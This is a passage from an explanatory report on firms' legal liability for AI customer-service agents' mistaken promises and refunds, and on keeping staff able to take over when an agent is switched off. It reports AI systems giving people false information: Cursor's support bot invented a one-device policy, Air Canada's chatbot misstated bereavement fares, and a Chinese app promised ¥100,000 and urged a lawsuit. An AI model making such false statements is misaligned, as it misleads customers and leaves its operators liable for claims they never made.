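A firm can also sue to get the money back. In England and most US states, a payer can generally recover money paid by mistake, even if the mistake was careless. The recipient has a defence if they changed their position in good faith because of the payment. Spending the $80 on rent that was due anyway wouldn't normally count, but spending it on a replacement they would not otherwise have bought might. The firm also has no claim if it owed the money after all, which can depend on what its agent told the customer.

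### Recalling and correcting a message

Once the recipient's mail server accepts an email, that server has its own copy, and the standard email protocol has no command for deleting it. Microsoft Outlook's recall feature works within an organisation because the organisation controls both mailboxes, but it doesn't remove a message from an outside customer's inbox. Gmail's "undo send" works with any recipient, but only because Gmail waits up to 30 seconds before sending. A retailer can delete a reply from the chat window on its own website, but the customer may have taken a screenshot.

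A correction can change only what the customer does next. A customer who was wrongly told that the return period is 60 days can still send the goods back in time if a week remains under the real policy, but a correction can't restore a missed deadline. A useful correction identifies the wrong statement, gives the right one and explains what the firm will do for people who have already acted on the wrong one. It should also offer a way to reach an employee, since the customer has just learned that the firm's automatic messages can be wrong.

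Cursor, the coding tool later involved in the PocketOS deletion, had to correct its own support agent in April 2025. Users were being logged out when they switched computers. One asked support about it and got a reply, signed "Sam", saying that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. Sam was an AI system, and there was no such policy. The reply spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and some users said they were cancelling.

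Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, wrote publicly that customers could use the tool on several machines. He attributed the logouts to a change meant to make sessions more secure. The company refunded the user who had complained and began labelling AI-written support emails. Correcting the false message was easier than withdrawing a promise, because the truth was better for customers.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

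The best-known ruling on a chatbot's promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, Canada. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel.

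Moffatt bought two flights and applied for a refund six days after booking the first. The airline refused to pay. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. An update would help later customers but not Moffatt, who had already flown.

The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation rather than as a broken contract. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this caused a loss. The airline owed the duty because Moffatt was a customer. The tribunal found the reliance reasonable because it saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. It also accepted that Moffatt would not have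 flown at the last minute at full price.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so this defence failed.

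Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 and would have paid C$979.48 at the reduced fare. The tribunal awarded the difference, C$650.88, plus C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, for a total of C$812.02. It did not deduct the C$200 coupon Air Canada had offered, because Moffatt had not accepted it. A firm that wants a goodwill payment to settle a complaint therefore needs the customer's agreement.

The reasoning depends on the customer having suffered a loss, so it is narrower than enforcing the chatbot's promise, even though the result looks the same. A person who read the same reply but never bought a ticket would have had no loss to claim.

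The decision is also weak as a precedent. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court. Hedley (2024), in a message to a mailing list for legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada presented so little evidence that a firm with clear contract terms and records of careful testing might do better. Arguing that nobody could have predicted the chatbot's answer probably would not help such a firm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) draws on cases from several common-law countries to argue that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not exactly how it comes about.

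### Rulings and disputes since then

In May 2026, a German court went further than the Canadian tribunal in a case that the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought against Aesthetify, which offers beauty treatments. Aesthetify's chatbot had told a visitor that the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both were doctors, but neither had a specialist qualification, and the company's website had never claimed that they did.

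After a warning letter, the company immediately switched the chatbot off, then changed the prompt and added a filter for the German word for a medical specialist. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm still ruled against the company, holding that the chatbot's answers were the company's own conduct. The law firm Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the company was responsible for the tool and had enough influence over it. The judges took the quick repair as proof of that influence, so it counted against the company.

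The court banned the company from repeating the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and ordered it to pay €260 towards the cost of the warning letter. No customer had to prove a loss, because German unfair-competition law covers statements likely to mislead consumers into a decision they would not otherwise make. The judgment was not yet final in June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

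A Chinese court reached a different result in January 2026. A general AI app had given a user false information about a university's campus. When the user objected, the app promised to pay ¥100,000 if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for nearly ¥10,000, Sixth Tone reported. The court dismissed the claim. Liang explains in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* that, under the ruling, an AI system can't act as its provider's representative, and its promise did not express the provider's intention. Chinese courts look instead for fault, such as missing warnings or inadequate safeguards.

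The different roles of the two chatbots help reconcile the cases. Air Canada's chatbot answered questions about the airline's own fares, so a passenger had good reason to believe it. The Chinese app was a general information service, and nobody would expect its operator to have approved a ¥100,000 bet about a university campus. A retailer's refund agent is much closer to the airline's chatbot, although a Chinese court might still not treat the agent's promise as the retailer's own.

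The Toronto dispute never reached a court. *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3 Over AI* (Edelstein, 2026) describes how a BMW dealership's chatbot offered Zach Giacomelli C$27,162.79 for his car. The chatbot had mistaken the amount he still owed on the car for the price the dealership was willing to pay. A salesperson then called to withdraw the offer and suggested C$20,000 at most. The dealership reinstated the original offer after CBC News contacted it.

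Nobody with legal power forced the dealership to pay, although the headline suggested otherwise. The dealers' association UCDA thought there was no enforceable contract, because Giacomelli had asked for a higher price instead of accepting. A lawyer consulted by CBC thought Giacomelli could reasonably have believed there was an agreement, since the chatbot had arranged a meeting to "lock it in". The dealership paid about C$7,000 more for the car than it wanted to, but avoided a lawsuit and further bad publicity.

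In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has told firms that they are as responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company supplied it. Its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), uses refunds as an example. The CMA advises firms to have someone with suitable experience regularly review the agent's decisions, and to correct prompts or procedures quickly if the agent gets customers' rights wrong. Fines for breaking consumer law can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. The guidance doesn't settle when an agent's mistaken promise becomes a binding contract.

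### Authority, reliance and known mistakes

Several older legal rules help answer that question. Under the US rule of apparent authority, someone a firm never authorised can still bind it if the firm's own conduct led a customer to reasonably believe that the person could act for it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies this rule to customer service chatbots, which carry the firm's branding and have an official role. The retailer's private instruction to refuse refunds after 30 days would then be no defence against a customer who couldn't have known about it.

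The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as a tool rather than an agent in the legal sense. This may make little practical difference, because a firm is still communicating when it uses a tool to do so.

In most US states, a customer's reliance can also make a firm's promise binding without a contract. The firm must have had reason to expect the customer to act on the promise, the customer must have done so, and enforcement must be necessary to avoid injustice. English law is narrower. A customer can usually use reliance on a promise as a defence against the firm's claim, but reliance does not give the customer a new right to sue.

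A customer who knows that the firm has made a mistake is in a weaker legal position. Someone who is refunded $80 for an $80 kettle may not know that the order was too old to qualify, but a customer who persuades the agent to promise $8,000 for the same kettle can hardly think the retailer meant to offer that much.

It is harder to say who knew what when programs make the contract on both sides, as in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that supplied most of the buy and sell orders on its exchange. With few orders left, Quoine's system wrongly treated two traders as unable to repay their loans and automatically bought the cryptocurrency ether for them at the best available price.

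That price, about 10 bitcoin for each ether, was roughly 250 times the market rate. It came from the software of another trading firm, B2C2, whose director Maxime Boonen had programmed it in advance so that the software could keep running when it had too few orders to work from. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether in 13 trades. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

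Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a term and the other actually knew about the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known and took unfair advantage. Since neither firm knew about the trades when they happened, the judges had to decide whose knowledge to examine.

The majority looked at the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen. B2C2's software always gave the same output for the same input, so his reasons for programming the price explained what the software did. The court asked whether he had expected only a mistaken trader to accept the price and had meant to exploit the mistake. It also considered anything he learned up to the moment of the trades, so that a firm can't discover an error and profit by leaving its program running.

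The majority found no such knowledge or exploitation. It also held that the traders had been wrong about the circumstances in which they would trade, not about a term of the contract. The exchange's terms described a completed order as irreversible. Quoine pointed to a separate risk statement that allowed it to cancel trades at "aberrant" prices, but the court held that the contract gave it no such right. Quoine was therefore liable for breach of contract, although it won its appeal on a separate claim for breach of trust. Jonathan Mance, one of the five judges, dissented, arguing that any reasonable trader would have recognised such prices as a fundamental error.

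It is unclear how far this reasoning extends to agents built on language models. Their answers vary, and their developers don't choose each one, so a programmer's intentions explain much less. A firm that wants to cancel its agent's obvious errors should clearly state its right to do so in the terms customers accept, although consumer law may limit its use of such a term.

### Errors made with electronic agents in US law

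Under two US laws, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) and the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract can be valid even if a program formed it. UETA is a model law that every state except New York has adopted. Under UETA, this holds even if no person reviewed the result. E-SIGN requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the person it would bind.

UETA also has a rule on errors, but it mainly protects customers. Someone who mistakenly orders 11 kettles instead of one from a firm's automated system can get out of the order if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must also promptly notify the firm, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. A screen asking the customer to confirm the quantity would usually keep the rule from applying.

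The rule does not let a firm avoid the effect of an error made by its own agent. UETA leaves such errors to the contract and to each state's ordinary law of mistake. In most states, the retailer would have to show that it made a serious mistake about a basic assumption of the deal and had not taken on the risk of that mistake. It would also have to show that enforcing the deal would be unconscionable, or that the customer had reason to know of the mistake or had caused it. The retailer would probably fail to show this for an $80 refund that looked normal to the customer.

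### What the retailer should do about the 15 refunds

The retailer could honour all 15 refunds, ask all 15 customers for the money back, or honour only the refunds that customers relied on. The comparison below rests on invented figures:

- Staff time costs $30 an hour. A short message takes five minutes, finding out whether a customer relied on the refund takes 30, and requesting repayment takes 45.
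- Of the customers asked to repay, 40% do.
- Each request has a one-in-ten chance of losing a customer whose future orders would have earned $300, an expected loss of $30.
- Five of the 15 customers relied on the refund, for instance by buying a replacement.

| | Honour all | Reclaim all | Honour where the customer relied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds paid | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Money recovered | $0 | $480 | $320 |
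| Staff time | $38 | $338 | $450 |
| Lost goodwill | $0 | $450 | $300 |
| Total cost | $1,238 | $1,508 | $1,630 |
| Legal exposure | Very little | Disputes with customers who relied | Disputes over who relied |

Honouring everything is cheapest, even before counting any legal costs. Reclaiming would be cheaper only if at least ten of the 15 customers repaid. Honouring only where the customer relied follows the law most closely, but it costs the most here because staff have to investigate every case to recover four payments of $80.

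Larger refunds change the result. If they averaged $800, honouring them all would cost about $12,000, reclaiming them all about $8,000, and honouring only those that customers had relied on about $9,550. The retailer would have to weigh the saving of roughly $1,560 from reclaiming every refund against the risk of pursuing five people who have a good defence. Checking for reliance first is worth the money if those disputes would cost more than about $310 each on average.

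The sums don't account for returned goods. If a customer has sent back a kettle, the retailer can't fairly reclaim the $80 refund and keep the kettle, and posting it back would add to the cost of recovering the money.

Three of the 15 refunds were for damage claims without a photograph, and these also need checking before anyone calls them wrong. In Britain, a customer with faulty goods has rights under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, whatever the retailer's policy on photographs. If the goods were faulty, the retailer may have owed the money anyway.

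For refunds of this size, the retailer should let customers keep the money and tell them so in one short email. The email should also say that the refund was outside the normal policy and that the 30-day limit applies to future orders. The retailer can reasonably pursue only customers who lied to get a refund.

The 14 customers who were told about the 60-day limit but received no refund need a quicker answer. If all 14 returned an $80 order, honouring the promise would cost $1,120. The retailer could instead correct the date and give each customer seven more days to return their order, which would protect anyone whose 30 days ran out before the correction arrived. Anyone who has already posted the goods back should get the refund the agent promised.

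## Cases and studies of lost human capacity to take work back

Employees have to make all these repairs, and customers keep contacting the firm while the agent is off. An earlier version of the agent can often respond to them, but employees must do so when no version can run safely, for instance because every version reads the same corrupted memory or the supplier has withdrawn the model. A firm's fallback capacity is the trained staff, access and procedures that let it do the work while the agent is off. Without this capacity, stopping the agent can be too disruptive even if the kill switch works.

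### What goes missing after a full rollout

The retailer can easily see that staff numbers have fallen, but it may not notice other losses until the day of the outage. It may have closed employees' accounts on the order system to save licence fees, or lowered the amount each employee can refund. If one supervisor looks after 15 people, another 210 employees need 14 more supervisors. The written refund procedure may be out of date because, whenever the policy changed, someone updated the agent's prompt but not the staff guide.

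Hiring is too slow to help. If recruiting and training take six weeks and the retailer starts hiring on the first day of a two-week outage, the new staff will begin work a month after the outage ends.

In Sinch's survey, 35% of respondents named extra work for support staff as the main consequence of a failed agent, and 34% named damage to the brand. Sinch points out that a support team staffed on the assumption that the agent works suddenly has to handle everything when it fails, which is hardest during a product launch or a seasonal peak. The survey doesn't show how much the work increased or whether the staff coped.

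### A two-week outage at the retailer

Suppose the retailer's agent now handles 70% of 12,000 daily contacts, and the retailer has reduced its staff to the 90 people a day needed to handle the other 3,600 at 40 contacts each. Switching the agent off would give staff another 8,400 contacts a day. Handling them would take another 210 people a day, or 294 employees if each works five days a week. If the existing staff work 25% overtime, they can handle 900 of the additional contacts, and the other 7,500 join a queue.

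Some customers who get no answer will write again. The last column of the table assumes that each day's new repeat contacts equal 5% of the queue, so that the queue after *n* days is

*B*ₙ = 1.05 × *B*ₙ₋₁ + 7,500.

| Day | Queue without repeat contacts | Queue with repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| 3 | 22,500 | 23,600 |
| 7 | 52,500 | 61,100 |
| 14 | 105,000 | 147,000 |

Even without repeats, a customer who joined the queue on day 14 would wait more than three weeks if the agent stayed off and staff answered in order. Someone asking about a return with a 30-day limit could easily miss the deadline.

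The queue also remains after the outage ends. If the agent comes back and takes only its usual share of new contacts, staff working the same overtime need 117 days to clear 105,000 old ones. If the agent also takes 70% of the queue, they need 35 days. But giving a newly repaired agent 73,500 contacts at once is risky. If the repair failed and 5% of those contacts ended in a wrong refund, the retailer would pay out 3,675 of them, worth $294,000. The agent should start on a small part of the queue, as any new release would.

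The figure of 210 people may be too high. The agent took the easy contacts, so the 40 a day that each employee handles are mostly hard ones. If each employee could answer 60 easy contacts a day, 140 extra people would be enough, though that is still more than the retailer's whole daily staff.

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, launched an AI customer service assistant in February 2024. In its first month, the assistant handled 2.3 million service chats, two-thirds of the total, according to Customer Experience Dive. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents. The company had already stopped hiring in late 2023. Its staff fell from about 4,500 to 3,500 as Klarna didn't replace people who left, according to Fortune (2025).

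Klarna's human support agents mostly worked for outsourcing companies. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later said that nobody had lost their job, because those companies moved the agents to other clients. That was better for the agents than redundancy, but it had the same effect on Klarna's fallback capacity, because people who knew its customers were now busy working for other firms.

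In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had led to "lower quality", and that customers should always be able to reach a person. Klarna began hiring again, but Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that the pilot had only two freelance agents, that Klarna was otherwise still not replacing people who left, and that a spokesperson called the company "very much still AI-first".

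The assistant kept running throughout, and by November 2025 it was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, according to CXM (2025). CX Foundation (2026) reported in February that Klarna was recruiting its own customers as part-time agents, for a service in which AI gives basic help and people provide a "VIP" version. Siemiatkowski expected total staff, then about 3,000, to fall below 2,000 by 2030.

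Klarna's spending on customer service and operations rose 14% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, from $51 million to $58 million (Klarna, 2026). That was faster than the 8% growth in active customers, but the category covers more than human support. Klarna has also continued to add AI services, including an assistant for shopping, bookings and returns that it gave to a small group of users in November 2026 (EconoTimes, *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group of Early Users*).

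Based on Klarna's own figure for late 2025, switching off its customer service assistant would immediately create work for 853 full-time people. Part-time agents who choose their own hours could do some of it, depending on how many could log in that day.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank told a union that it would cut 90 jobs. A new AI voice bot on its customer inquiries line was to replace 45 of them, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot, which sorts incoming calls, had reduced call volume by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*.

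Staff disagreed. The Finance Sector Union says in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* that calls were rising and managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

On 21 August the bank reversed the decision. It told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", and that it had apologised to the 45 employees. They could keep their jobs, move to another role at the bank or leave with a payment. According to the union's account in *WIN*, managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months.

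Even if the bank's figure was accurate, a drop of 2,000 calls a week could hardly justify 45 job cuts on its own. That is about 44 calls per person, so each call would have to take about 50 minutes to fill a 38-hour week. The bot may also have shortened the calls that still reached people.

The bank could correct this mistake cheaply because the 45 people still worked there. If they had already left, it would have had to recruit and train replacements while call volume was rising.

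Commonwealth Bank has since cut more jobs and extended its use of AI. In July 2026 it planned for more parts of the bank to use an agent that directs customers to support (iTnews, *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*). By September the union had counted more than 1,000 jobs cut that year (Information Age, *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts*, 2026). The September round included 172 technology jobs, so the total is weak evidence about the call centre. In November the heads of Australia's four largest banks faced a parliamentary committee over such cuts (The Queenslander, *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts*, 2026).

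The bank said over 500 people whose jobs it cut in 2026 had moved to other roles within the bank. Employees like these can be a useful reserve because they know the firm's customers and systems. They can return quickly only if the firm keeps a list of them and renews their access.

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank both changed policy, deciding over weeks or months how many people they wanted alongside their AI. In an emergency reversion, by contrast, the agent is doing harm and people have to take over its work within hours. Neither company announced that it was switching its system off, so neither case shows whether the remaining staff could have replaced it.

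### Whether people lose the skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. But people can't watch closely for long when almost nothing happens, and their skills fade without practice. The operator has to step in when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge added that early automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have that experience. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

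Bainbridge also pointed out that an operator needs to know the current state of the process before taking over. For the retailer, this means knowing which refunds the agent has already paid and what it has promised in each open conversation.

The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced an AI tool that highlights possible growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the tool arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the tool.

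The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of centres without the tool. Different patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop, and three months is too short to show whether the effect lasts.

A doctor has to notice a small growth in a moving image, but a support employee handling a refund can reread the order, look up the rule or ask a colleague. The closest office equivalent to the doctor is probably a reviewer who approves the agent's proposed refunds all day and gradually stops looking for errors. The retailer's staff are worse off in one respect, because they may not have handled a routine refund for a year, whereas the doctors kept performing colonoscopies.

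*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm whose staff had relied for years on software that automated part of their work. Neither the staff nor their managers noticed that the staff's skills had eroded until the firm stopped using the software. This is very close to the retailer's situation, but the study covers a single firm and its evidence is mostly interviews.

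*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) provides evidence that using AI does not always erode workers' skills. It covers more than 5,000 customer support agents, many of whom got a tool that suggested replies. During outages of the tool, those who had used it still worked faster than they had before it was introduced, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely, apparently because they had learned from it. But these workers kept answering customers throughout, so the result is stronger evidence about AI that assists staff than about AI that replaces them.

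No study from 2026 or earlier appears to measure how well support staff handle work that an AI agent has been doing for them for months. Until one does, a firm can get a better answer by testing its own employees than by applying the colonoscopy figures to them.

### Practising without the agent

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift. The retailer can do this without fully shutting down its agent. The agent handles about 350 contacts an hour, and sending 35 of them to seven employees would test the employees' skills and access while making few customers wait.

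The retailer should measure how many contacts each person finishes, how many logins fail, how long approvals take and how often the written procedure is wrong. If people finish 32 contacts a day instead of 40, switching off the agent requires about 263 extra people rather than 210. Some drills should start without warning and include a night shift, since a team that has had a week to prepare will perform better than it normally would. The person who would press the kill switch should take part, so the drill also tests how quickly the contacts reach employees.

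### What the remedies cost

Practice keeps the existing 90 people a day ready but doesn't add more. The table uses invented figures to compare practice with four other remedies. Staff time costs $30 an hour, or $240 a day. The contracted reserves cost $20 per person per day to keep available and $300 per person for each day worked. The last column assumes one two-week outage every ten years.

| Remedy | Yearly cost | Contacts covered per day of outage | Cost per contact covered |
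|---|---|---|---|
| 60 extra employees at work every day | $5.3 million | 2,400 | $1,560 |
| 100 contracted reserves | $730,000, plus $30,000 for each day of use | 4,000 | $140 |
| Simpler automated service | $150,000 | 3,360 | $32 |
| One practice day a month for each employee | $360,000 | None by itself | Not applicable |
| Shutting down refunds only | Little, once the switches exist | 5,880 stay with the agent | Close to zero |

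The retained team is by far the most expensive option if its members do nothing else. On ordinary days they could review the agent's decisions, which would also help the retailer find faults sooner. The cost of fallback would then be only the part of their time that the retailer wouldn't otherwise pay for.

Contracted reserves are cheaper because other clients share the cost, but if many of those clients use the same model and it fails, they will all call the outsourcing company at once. The contract should guarantee how many people will come and when they will start. The retailer also has to keep the reserves' training and system access current.

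A simpler automated service might be a parcel-tracking page or a menu with fixed answers. An ordinary account page can answer Siemiatkowski's example of an easy question, whether a customer has already paid. The table uses an assumed figure of 40% for the share of the agent's contacts that such a service can handle. Because the service uses no language model or agent memory, the agent's fault shouldn't affect it.

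Partial shutdown is the cheapest remedy when the fault is confined to one task. Suppose 30% of the agent's contacts, or 2,520 a day, involve a refund decision. The agent could still collect the order number and any photographs, then pass the case to an employee. If each decision takes five minutes instead of the usual 12, the day's refunds need 210 hours. Overtime supplies 180 of them, so the retailer needs about four more people a day rather than 210 people. This works only if the agent's case notes are reliable, and it doesn't help if the whole agent is unsafe.

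### How far a rollout should go

Each increase in the agent's share adds to the work people would have to take back and, if the firm cuts staff to match, reduces the number of people who could take it. Let *a* be the agent's share of *D* daily contacts, *o* the overtime staff can work as a fraction of normal hours, *s* the share of the agent's contacts that a simpler service can handle, and *R* the daily contacts that reserves can take. The firm can cover a full shutdown if

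*a* ≤ (*o* + *R*/*D*) / (1 + *o* − *s*).

If 25% overtime is the retailer's only backup, it should give the agent no more than 20% of the work. The simpler service raises that limit to 29%, and the 100 reserves raise it to 69%, just short of the agent's actual 70%. If the retailer can tolerate a queue, it can set the limit somewhat higher. It can also set a separate limit for each task, letting the agent handle nearly all tracking questions but a smaller share of refunds.

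The formula assumes that staff numbers fall as soon as the agent's share rises, though a firm can choose to reduce staff more slowly. If the retailer had started with 300 people a day and, like Klarna, stopped replacing those who left, losing 20% a year would take it more than five years to get down to 90. That would give it time to find out how often it needs to stop the agent. But it can't choose who leaves, and it may lose the people who know the old procedures best.

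Keeping all 210 people as idle capacity would cancel the agent's savings, which are their wages of about $18.4 million a year, before the agent's own costs. The practice days, the simpler service and the reserves together cost about $1.2 million a year, or 7% of those wages, and with overtime they would cover 8,260 of the 8,400 contacts.

Even 7% may be too much. An ordinary contact costs the retailer $6 in staff time, and paying $140 to answer one during a rare outage makes little sense if the customer could have waited. A bank whose customers can't unblock their cards, or a pharmacy that can't confirm prescriptions, has a much better reason to pay. Reserves are also easier to justify when outages are more frequent, since they cost about $21 per contact with one outage a year instead of one every ten years.

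But fallback capacity also helps before anyone knows whether the agent needs to be stopped, because it makes a mistaken stop cheaper. Suppose each delayed contact costs $5 in lost business. Stopping the whole agent for a day then costs $42,900, including overtime. A faulty version that wrongly refunds an extra 4% of 8,400 contacts loses $26,880 a day. Under the expected-loss rule for rollbacks, the retailer should stop the whole agent only once it is 61% sure of a fault. If the retailer can hand just the refund decisions to employees, a needless stop costs about $7,200, and it should stop the agent's refunds once it is 21% sure.
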